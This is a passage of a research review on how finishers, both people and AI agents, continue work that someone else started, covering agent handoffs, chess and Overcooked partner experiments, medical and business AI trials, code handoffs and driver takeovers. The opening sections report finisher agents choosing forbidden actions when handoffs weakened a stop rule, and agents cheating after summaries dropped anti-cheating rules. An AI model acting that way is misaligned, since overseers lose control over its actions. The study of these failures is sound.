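The researchers then tried to repair 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened the rule. Before any repair, finishers chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative reduced the rate to zero. Telling the finisher to check for authorization, without changing the handoff, reduced it to 1.6%, but another agent that later used the handoff would still get the weakened rule. In a separate comparison, adding only the missing condition, that approval had not been given, left the rate at 73.4%, while adding only an explicit instruction to stop reduced it to zero.

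These figures don't show how often rules weaken in practice, because Sun and colleagues deliberately produced the rewritten handoffs and told the finisher to treat the handoff as authoritative and its caveats as no reason to stop. The models also varied widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose the forbidden action, while one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it 58.3% of the time.

Ordinary summaries lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that people gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A finisher can often infer a missing feature from the files, but it can't tell from them which files it was supposed to leave alone.

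The losses grow when each summary is based on the one before. In tests where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary left out 0.92 rules on average and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the prompt had asked the agents to keep such constraints. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows showed no measurable change in task scores when they summarized more often, so a test that measures only the finished program can miss the loss. Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating they observed had begun before the first summary.

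### What a record can't supply

A one-line note is enough in the two-step example because the starter knows the winning action, but a starter that stops halfway through a difficult repair usually doesn't know how to finish it. Its record can rule out some approaches, but the finisher still has to find one that works. No finisher completed more than 28.2% of KC and Budathoki's 110 unfinished repairs with any kind of record.

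Weak finishers can still gain a good deal from the full log. With it, Devstral completed 24.5% of those 110 repairs, about the same as Qwen with the files alone (23.6%). Without a record, Devstral evidently completed fewer repairs than it could have because it lacked information about the earlier work.

Even correct guidance may not help a finisher that lacks the necessary skill. Li and Goyal's models rarely solved the hardest math problems even after a stronger model had started them, and they did no better when they had been trained on that stronger model's solutions. General advice on how to approach a problem has a similar limit. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports that written guidance gave more help to models that were already more accurate, and raised the high-capability group's accuracy from 59.0% to 64.3%.

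If a starter expects a less skilled finisher, writing a better record is therefore not always enough. If the finisher couldn't carry out the next step even with a full explanation, the starter has to do that step itself or choose an easier route.

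## Game experiments: strong players with weaker partners

Games are convenient for testing whether a strong starter can choose easier routes for a weaker finisher, because a program can replay a position many times and each game has a clear result. In most of the games below, the partners share the play throughout, so the weaker one repeatedly has to continue from what the stronger one has done.

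### Sharing a side in chess

Chess engines have been stronger than any person since about 2005, but people often can't follow up the moves that engines recommend. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations therefore often have limited practical value for human players.

Hamade and colleagues built two team games to test whether a strong engine can allow for a weaker partner. Each team pairs a strong engine with Maia, a program that plays like a fairly weak person. The University of Toronto CSSLab (2020) trained Maia on human games to play the most human-like move instead of the best one, and made nine versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900. Both teams have a Maia, so a difference in results comes from the strong engines.

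In the first game, a coin toss decides which partner makes each of the team's moves. If a plan needs the engine to make the next three moves, there is only a one-in-eight chance that the engine will get to make them all. Suppose an expert and a guesser shared the choices this way in the two-step example, and two correct choices had to follow the risky step. The risky step would then average only 0.125, against 0.5 for the safe one.

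In the second game, hand and brain, the strong engine names a piece and Maia decides where to move it. Suppose the best knight move would give the team an 80% chance of winning, but Maia finds it only one time in four and otherwise plays a knight move worth 40%. Naming the knight is then worth 50%. If every likely rook move is worth 60%, the engine should name the rook, even though the best move on the board is a knight move.

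The standard of comparison was Leela, a near-optimal engine based on AlphaZero. It chooses moves as if strong play will follow. Hamade and colleagues designed three kinds of agent that don't:

- One searches ahead as engines normally do, but uses a model of Maia to predict the moves Maia would make.
- Another looks only a short way ahead. It averages over who might move next and what they might play, and picks the option with the best average.
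- The third learns by reinforcement learning, playing the team game itself with Maia as its partner.

Each agent design replaces the optimal value with an estimate of what the actual team can achieve. Teams led by these agents outperformed teams led by Leela, even though the agents lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. Accounting for the weaker players therefore helped the team more than Leela's extra strength did. Hamade and colleagues also put Maia in the strong role as a control, which rules out the explanation that a good partner for Maia only has to play like Maia. The strong player needs both the skill to find good moves and some idea of what will happen when Maia takes over.

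An engine can also win more of these games without helping its partner, by leading the other team's weak player into mistakes. Hamade and colleagues separated *helping*, where the agent's own partner makes less serious mistakes, from *tricking*, where the opposing Maia makes more serious ones, and they also identified indirect effects. Only helping matters for a handoff, because someone who finishes a colleague's report has no opponent to trick. If some of the improvement in team chess results came from tricking, those results overstate how much the partner gained.

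A better team result also doesn't mean that the pair is better than the engine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes AI that improves a person's play from a combination that outperforms the AI by itself. Leela would presumably beat any team that lets Maia make half its moves. The argument for a skill-compatible engine applies when the weaker partner has to take part.

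### A few engine moves at the right moment

A strong engine can change a weaker player's game with very few moves if it picks the moment well. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured this to find out how much a chess player could gain by cheating only occasionally. Both players were copies of the engine Stockfish, limited to a rating of 1500, roughly that of a person past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy watched the game and could replace a few of White's moves. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and White scored about 0.51 without help. Each average comes from a million games:

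| Engine moves allowed | Random moments | Fixed thresholds | Comparison with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |

Replacing one of the weak player's moves at a random moment made no real difference, and even five replacements at random moments (0.585) helped less than one well-timed replacement. At most points in a game, the weak player would have found a reasonable move anyway, or the replacement would not have changed the result.

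The threshold method compares the expected score after the weak player's likely moves with the expected score after the strong engine's, using ten samples of each, and steps in if the gap is large enough. With one move available, the best threshold was 0.205. With three, the threshold rose from 0.133 to 0.147 to 0.193 as the helper used up its moves, making it more selective. The helper used all three in only 44% of games, often holding back because White was already winning.

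To get these expected scores, Keren converted Stockfish's evaluations into the average results that followed in actual games, separately for each move number, and found that the method then worked substantially better. In effect, this replaces a strong player's estimate of the position with an estimate of how weak players will score from it.

The method in the last column estimates how much a strong move now would change the final result if weak play followed on both sides. With the weak player as F, this is the strong move's advantage, A^F. The method then uses 100,000 recorded games to predict the largest gain a later opportunity would offer, and intervenes only if the present gain compares well with that. For two moves, it also counts what the second could add after the first.

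Keren also tested a version with hindsight, which played out the game twice, once with help at the chosen moment and once with help at the next opportunity, and kept the better result. The average rose from 0.705 to 0.743. This is weak evidence that the timing could improve, because keeping the better of two uncertain results raises the average even when neither moment is better.

People would probably gain less from the same help. In online games between people rated about 1500, players with an expected score of 0.75 at move 30 averaged 0.64, while the engine averaged 0.81. People scored about 0.08 less than the engine across the positions Keren compared, so he lowers the one-move result from 0.71 to 0.63 for human play. That correction may be too small, because the gap was widest for large advantages, which a well-timed engine move is meant to create.

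### Choosing the move for the person who continues

Keren's helper considers the weak player when deciding when to intervene, but still plays the move that the strong engine rates highest. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) also consider the player who will finish the game when choosing the move itself. If the helper makes only one move, the best choice is the one with the highest Q^F, where F is the person who plays the rest of the game.

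They estimated Q^F with a model trained, like Maia, to imitate people, using 256 million positions from online games. The model took the player's rating as an input. They replaced one move in each of 500,000 positions and had the model play out the rest of the game 64 times. For players rated 800, the move chosen for them had a win rate more than two percentage points higher than Stockfish's move. For players rated 2400, the difference was about 0.3 points.

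Frequent help reversed the ranking. In full simulated games at a rating of 800, moves chosen to suit the player won more than Stockfish's when the helper made up to half of that player's moves. At 2400, this held only up to about 5%. Above those rates, Stockfish's moves won more because the person was no longer the one finishing the game. An assistant that intends to keep helping should include its own later moves in the estimate, as in the models of partial acceptance described earlier.

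The simulation uses the same model to choose the moves and to stand in for the people, which favors the method. Narayanan and colleagues therefore ran a trial with 20 players, in positions where the model predicted a lead of at least 20 points over Stockfish's move. The actual lead was more than 35 points for the weakest players, but the strongest players showed none. Positions chosen for a large predicted lead tend to include some where the prediction is too high, so some shortfall isn't surprising. But the trial does show that the model correctly predicted which move would do better for players rated below 2000, though not by how much.

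### Overcooked and the trouble with self-play

Much of the research on working with weaker or unfamiliar partners uses a cooking game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, repeating this as many times as they can. The partners act at the same time, so there is no single handoff, but an onion in a half-full pot is useful only if somebody adds the rest.

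At the time, the usual way to train a strong game-playing agent was *self-play*, in which it practices against copies of itself. This works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes can only help. In one of Carroll and colleagues' small examples, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a cooperative game, planning for a perfect partner can hurt the agent. For example, an agent that aims for a reward of 8, which depends on its partner making the right choice, gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

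To test this, researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens and trained two models to imitate them, each on a different half of the recordings. A new agent trained with one model as its partner, and the other model stood in for a person in the test. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the simulated person, and they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent that had trained with a human model did much better.

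With 60 real people, the difference was smaller. The agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchen setups and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people made up for the self-play agents' habits. For example, the agents always tried to leave a cramped kitchen by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. The simulated person couldn't learn, so the simulation made inflexible agents look worse than they were with people.

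The benefit also depended on the quality of the human model. In two kitchens where the model imitated people poorly, the agent trained with it didn't do as well. In another test, a planning program did well with an exact model of its partner, but with a slightly different model it could get stuck in a loop and do much worse. Relying on a detailed but wrong prediction of the finisher can therefore be more harmful than using a cruder method.

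Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result, that the human model was useful only because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but their suggestion to train one agent across many kitchens, where self-play might produce more general habits, turned out to be a good one.

### Partners never met before

Later research mostly replaced the single human model with a varied group of artificial partners. Overcooked researchers usually call this form of ad hoc teamwork *zero-shot coordination*. One common method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents and saves copies of each one early, midway and late in training. A new agent then learns to work with all the saved copies, which differ in skill.

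Partners can differ in habits as well as skill. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the training partners were deliberately given different habits, such as which way to walk around a ring-shaped kitchen. Of the four agents tested with 25 people in that kitchen, only the one trained with these partners scored above the average for playing with an expert human.

A person may also want something the score doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a player prefers tomatoes. An agent trained only with partners seeking the highest score spoiled the player's tomato soup. More skill at the official task wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent misjudged what its partner was trying to finish.

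For years, nearly all this research tested agents with new partners in kitchens the agents had already trained in. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kunal Jha and colleagues that roughly followed a proposal by Carroll and colleagues. A self-play agent trained across many generated kitchens, without any human data, learned to work with people it had never encountered, so variety in tasks could replace some of the variety in partners.

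Zhang and colleagues found that training on many layouts couldn't fully replace training with varied partners. In a simple game where two agents must meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play on many layouts coped with new layouts but often failed with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as their own agent, which had trained on many layouts with partners saved at several stages of training. Their agent also learned to predict the game's state a moment later, which is hard without some idea of what the partner will do.

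They then had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. Their agent had the highest average score in both, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of the others had trained in them. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

In one example from the tests, an agent chooses a different step in the same position depending on who will continue the task. The agent is holding an onion between two pots. With a well-trained partner, it usually drops the onion in the nearest pot, since the partner will probably bring another. With a partner from an early stage of training, it tends to turn to the other pot, which needs only one more onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The agent isn't told how skilled its partner is and has to work this out from the partner's behavior during the game.

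These partners were artificial, though. With people, the agent's skill estimates only loosely matched the Overcooked experience they reported. Zhang and colleagues say the agent recognizes broad skill levels better than what a partner intends to do next, and that they don't fully understand why learning to predict the next moment helps. The experiment shows that their training works better with people, but not how much of the improvement comes from adjusting to each person's skill.

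People have to make similar judgments about an AI partner. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), players rated from 400 to 2200 played hand and brain with a version of Maia fixed at 1500, and chose when to name the piece and when to move it. The researchers didn't tell them Maia's strength, so they had to judge from its moves how far they could rely on it.

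### From games to other work

In these experiments, simulated partners predicted the direction of the effect with people better than its size. The advantage Carroll and colleagues found shrank with real people, and the chess model underrated its moves for weak players and overrated them for strong ones. Simulation may be enough to show that an agent should allow for a weaker partner, but a developer would need trials with people to measure how much this helps.

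Chess is also an unusually easy case. An online archive has billions of human games with ratings attached, every position has a fixed list of legal moves, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Few kinds of work have records like that. For open-ended writing or programming, the nearest equivalent to Maia is a simulated user, and the earlier studies found that many simulated users are too cooperative and forgiving. An assistant that planned its steps around one could make the same kind of mistake as the Overcooked planner that relied on the wrong model.

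Open-ended work allows communication that these games don't. The players in Overcooked can't talk, and an engine in the coin-toss game can't explain its plan to Maia, so the strong player can help its partner only through its choice of moves. A programmer can ask who will take over and what they know, leave a note, or stay available for questions. Some steps that would be too risky in the games may then be reasonable, provided the finisher can use the explanation.

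## Human experiments: people who finish what AI began

People learn from repeating a task, so researchers give each person the AI's work only a few times, usually at random, and compare groups. In most of these experiments, the AI proposes something and a person decides what to do with it.

### Better than a person alone, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person finished the task by making the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

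Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
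|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The first row matters to an organization that must keep a person in charge, for example for legal reasons. The second row matters to an organization that can choose who finishes the task. On average, that organization would have done better to let the stronger partner do the whole task.

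Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results include the AI working alone, so the second comparison has less evidence behind it than the first. It is also slightly biased against the combination, because picking the better of two measured scores favors whichever partner happened to do well in that experiment. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average is a good guide to a particular task. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

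In the 2024 analysis, what mattered most was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) when the AI was better. This agrees with the off-switch game, where waiting for a person's approval helps only if their judgment is good enough.

### Trust and discernment

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to believe the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task:

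| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A person with the final say can change the AI's result only where the two disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is right and the person wrong on 0.73 × 0.45 = 33% of the hotel reviews, and the reverse is true on 0.27 × 0.55 = 15%. To beat the AI, the person has to reject wrong advice at more than twice the rate they reject right advice. The actual score of 69% is what the pair would get if people kept their own answer in a random 22% of disagreements.

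For the birds, the two figures are 14% and 22%. The pair could beat the AI even if people rejected advice blindly, but couldn't reach 90% that way. To reach 90%, people would have to reject at least 78% of the wrong advice, even if they accepted all the right advice.

A person's *trust* is how often they accept advice overall, and their *discernment* is how much more often they accept it when it is right than when it is wrong. The acceptance rate in the earlier models of advice measures only trust. More trust could have raised the hotel score to 73% at most, while perfect discernment would have raised it to 88%. With the birds, complete trust would have lowered the score to 73%. An experiment that reports only the final score often can't show whether the finisher lacked trust or discernment.

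People can even appear more skilled because they trust an AI more. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions. Their invitations didn't mention that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate with the model but also relied on it when they shouldn't have. The model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample, so a physician could have scored well by copying it. A higher score with such a model is therefore weak evidence that the finisher can judge its work.

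*RareLens* (2026) found that physicians did substantially better with help from a model for rare diseases, but not as well as the model alone, which is the usual pattern.

### Sharing the work instead of judging it

In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the AI and the person each worked out a complete answer, so the person could then add little except a veto. Open-ended tasks such as writing are closer to a handoff, because the AI can do a routine part and leave the rest. In those tasks, the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.19, although the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. In decision tasks they fell short by 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44), and the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

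Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to conclude much. The 2026 analysis found better results on both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since experiments that divide the work probably differ from the others in many ways.

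In 2024, the evidence showed no significant difference between AIs that explained their answers and those that didn't, but in the newer experiments, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Generative models can explain themselves in ordinary language, which may help more than older systems' explanations did, but the analysis can't establish this. An explanation could also make people trust the AI more without helping them judge when it is right.

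### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested finishers with little medical knowledge. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions that led to their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

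The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people with one (1.45 to 2.13). The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while participants were right about 43% of the time, whether or not they had an assigned model.

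On average, the success rate fell by about 26 points between the first and second rows, and by at least 34 more between the second and third. So more than half of the drop came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

This later loss seems to reflect participants' difficulty in telling relevant conditions from irrelevant ones. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant (32.3% to 35.9%). Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant (36.3% to 41.4%), only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

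The earlier loss has more to do with communication. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

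The model alone had the full scenario, but in conversation it had only what the person typed, so the contrast between 95% and 34% doesn't measure the participants' competence as finishers. Liu and Qian avoided this problem by giving both finishers exact copies of one state. The equivalent here would be to give doctors the participants' conversations and ask them for the final answer. If the doctors did much better than the participants, the difference would be due to competence, and the doctors' remaining errors would largely reflect the conversation.

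Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated the assistant and looked for its failures in the wrong places. This is a more serious version of the problem with simulated users described earlier.

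### Newer models and trained finishers

The three models in that trial date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Most tests of newer models have no human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others on 17 scenarios, some with a structured list of findings and some written the way a patient would write. It responded to an evaluation of the consumer product ChatGPT Health. In that evaluation, as summarized in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the product sent more than half of emergencies to a check within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. Such tests show how a model responds to a given description, but they can't show whether a patient would supply that description or follow the advice.

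A better model could reduce the first of the two losses by asking for what the patient left out, as doctors do when they take a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the accepted final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

Brodeur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this with real patients. A system called AMIE interviewed 100 people by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases and in the top three in 75%. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. The system led the conversation and a professional took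 over from it, so the study avoids both weak points in the trial with the public. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the clinicians did better with AMIE's list than they would have without it.

Some medical training may be enough for people to gain a lot from a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others (odds ratio 7.0, confidence interval 3.8 to 14.4). On a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

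We can't tell from these studies whether the students succeeded because they were better finishers than the public. The tasks, models and comparison groups were different, and nearly all the students had used language models before. Training also isn't always enough. *RareLens* cites a randomized trial in which physicians' diagnostic reasoning barely improved when they had a language model, although the model alone scored much higher. An experiment would have to give laypeople, students and physicians the same cases and the same model to measure how much the finisher's training adds.

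### The same advice to stronger and weaker businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, came closer to comparing finishers on the same task. They gave a random half of 640 small business owners in Kenya access to a business adviser on WhatsApp, GPT-4 instructed to act as a Kenyan mentor, and gave the others a standard business guide. They then tracked revenues and profits.

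On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations.

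The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. In the earlier notation, the adviser's step a was about the same for everyone, but Q^F(s, a) was higher than the alternative for one kind of finisher and lower for the other. Expert ratings of the advice would not have revealed this difference, and neither would a trial that reported only the average.

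In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers say the key factor was the owner's judgment. This fits their finding about which advice people used, and poor communication is a less likely explanation than in the medical trial because the questions were similar. But the researchers randomly assigned the adviser, not the owners' earlier performance, so successful owners may also have had more cash to carry out a good idea, a better location, or customers who would tolerate a mistake. An owner with perfect judgment but no savings might have had to choose the cheap suggestion over the good one.

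The gain for the stronger group is also less certain than the gap between the groups, as the word "may" in the paper's summary indicates. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might offer fewer bad suggestions, which would help the owners who are worst at rejecting them. According to the theory, an adviser should also suggest fewer and safer steps to an owner who is likely to pick badly from a long list, just as the assistant in the two-step example should recommend the safe step to a user who seldom accepts advice. The adviser would then have to find out how the business is doing before it answers.

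### Extending code that someone else wrote with AI

In the trials so far, the person finished a task with the AI's advice at hand. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied a handoff between two people, where only the first could use AI. Their 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, developers added a feature with or without an AI assistant, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and added another feature without AI. The researchers judged the first developer's code mainly by how quickly the second could extend it, which amounts to measuring its continuation value.

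| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI (40 people) | Code written without AI (35 people) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Productivity as the finisher felt it, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In the first phase, developers with AI finished about 31% faster at the median, so the starters saved time with no detectable disadvantage to the finishers.

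"Detectable" matters because the interval is still consistent with the finisher needing another 38 minutes for AI-assisted code, about a fifth of the usual time. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect (0.66 standard deviations) but only a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. The times were also noisy. About half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers had to replace many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

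They also estimated that the second developer was 28% faster when the first was an advanced Java programmer instead of a beginner, but the interval ran from 58% faster to 13% slower. If the trial couldn't clearly detect the difference between a beginner's code and an advanced programmer's, it could easily have missed a difference due to AI.

The second phase randomized the finishers, but the starters had chosen whether to use AI, and those who used it included more Java beginners and fewer advanced programmers. The researchers adjusted for this in a separate analysis that focused on starters who used AI habitually. They estimated the effect on the second developer's time at −13%, with an interval from −45% to +33%, and found a small improvement in code quality of 0.10 points (0.02 to 0.19). The adjustment could only account for differences the researchers measured, and they measured skill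 through self-ratings.

Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working program. People who gave up have no finishing time, so code that frustrated people into quitting would not look slow in the table. If one kind of code made people quit more often, the comparison would favor that kind.

A finisher who succeeds may also leave problems for whoever comes next. Among the second developers who had AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated method worse, compared with 31% of the others. More of them also simplified one (20% against 9%), and the overall quality scores were about the same. The trial had only one handoff, so it can't show whether these changes would add up after five or ten.

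The finishers were mostly experienced, with a median age in the forties, and they worked without AI. A beginner might find the same code harder to extend, while someone with an AI assistant might hardly notice how it was written. The researchers collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, before many developers let agents write whole features. Their result is reassuring about code that a person wrote with an assistant and understood well enough to submit, but it is weaker evidence about code that nobody has read, or about whether a project's maintainers would accept it.

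### Drivers who take over from the car

In all of these trials, the finisher was ready to work when the handoff came. Drivers are often not ready when a car that drives itself most of the time signals them to take over. A driver may be looking at a phone, and has to notice the request, look up, understand the traffic and act.

Researchers study this in driving simulators, where they can stage the same emergency for every driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews three quantities that are easy to confuse. The *time budget* is how much warning the driver gets before the car reaches the hazard. *Takeover time* is how long the driver takes to respond. *Takeover performance* is how well they drive after taking over.

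Drivers who take over quickly from an automated car don't necessarily drive well. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds of warning before an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse, because the shorter warning hurried them into acting before they had taken in the situation. Judging handoffs by takeover time alone would therefore wrongly favor the shorter warning.

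Distraction slows people down without any such benefit. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took longer to respond if they had been holding a device or doing something that required them to look away. They responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the experiment. Response times also vary widely when nothing is urgent. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people take back control at their own pace on a simulated motorway, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

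The cliff road and the two-step example treat the finisher's skill as fixed before the handoff, but a driver's ability to take over depends on what they were doing while the car drove. Suppose a driver needs four seconds to take over safely when attentive and seven after reading a message. If the car hands over five seconds before an obstacle, the driver has time to avoid an accident only if they were paying attention, even though the road and speed are the same. The theory can still describe this if the state includes the driver's attention, as it includes the visible history for Liu and Qian. A car that records only the positions of the vehicles around it would then be missing the most important variable, the driver's attention.

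The automation also affects that variable. A driver whose car has driven smoothly for an hour has reason to stop watching, so automation that starts the task better can leave the person who finishes it less prepared. The second stage of Straitouri and colleagues' training method allows for a similar effect.

The advantage of these experiments over the medical and business trials is that researchers can assign distraction at random, and so measure the effect of attention separately from the driver's skill. But participants in a simulator can't get hurt, and they know a takeover is coming. A driver who hasn't had to take over in months may be slower than anyone in the laboratory.

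An obvious remedy is to give a distracted driver more warning, as *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes. The car then has to monitor the driver as well as the road, and predict situations it can't handle early enough to give the extra warning. If it can't give enough warning, it may have to slow down or stop by itself, because the driver may not be able to take over in time.

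## Agents in use: what is left for people to finish

A driver has seconds to take over from a car, but someone who receives a report or a code change from an AI agent can usually read it before deciding whether to use, repair or discard it. The work is worth the time and trouble it saves that person. Measuring this directly would take a new measurement for every recipient, so developers mostly rely on proxy scores, which can differ widely for the same piece of work.

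### Checkpoints, tests and acceptance

One approach gives credit for each part of a task that the agent completes. *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark that Xu, Song and colleagues released in 2024, simulates a small software company and divides each task into checkpoints worth points:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 if the whole task is complete

An agent that earns three of four points gets 0.375, not 0.75, because a partly finished task is usually worth less than the fraction completed. But the deduction is the same whatever the task is and whoever finishes it. The missing point might be for sending a finished file to a colleague, which takes a minute, or for finding the cause of an error, which could take all day.

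Automatic tests are the usual way to score code. They take little effort to run and give the same result every time, but they check only what their author thought of. They can also reject good work, for example when they require the exact wording of an error message.

A third kind of score measures whether the person responsible for the work would accept it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and worked for more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including less serious ones such as readability.

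In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the program's behavior would pass. The change still fails a blocker, because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the message to different places.

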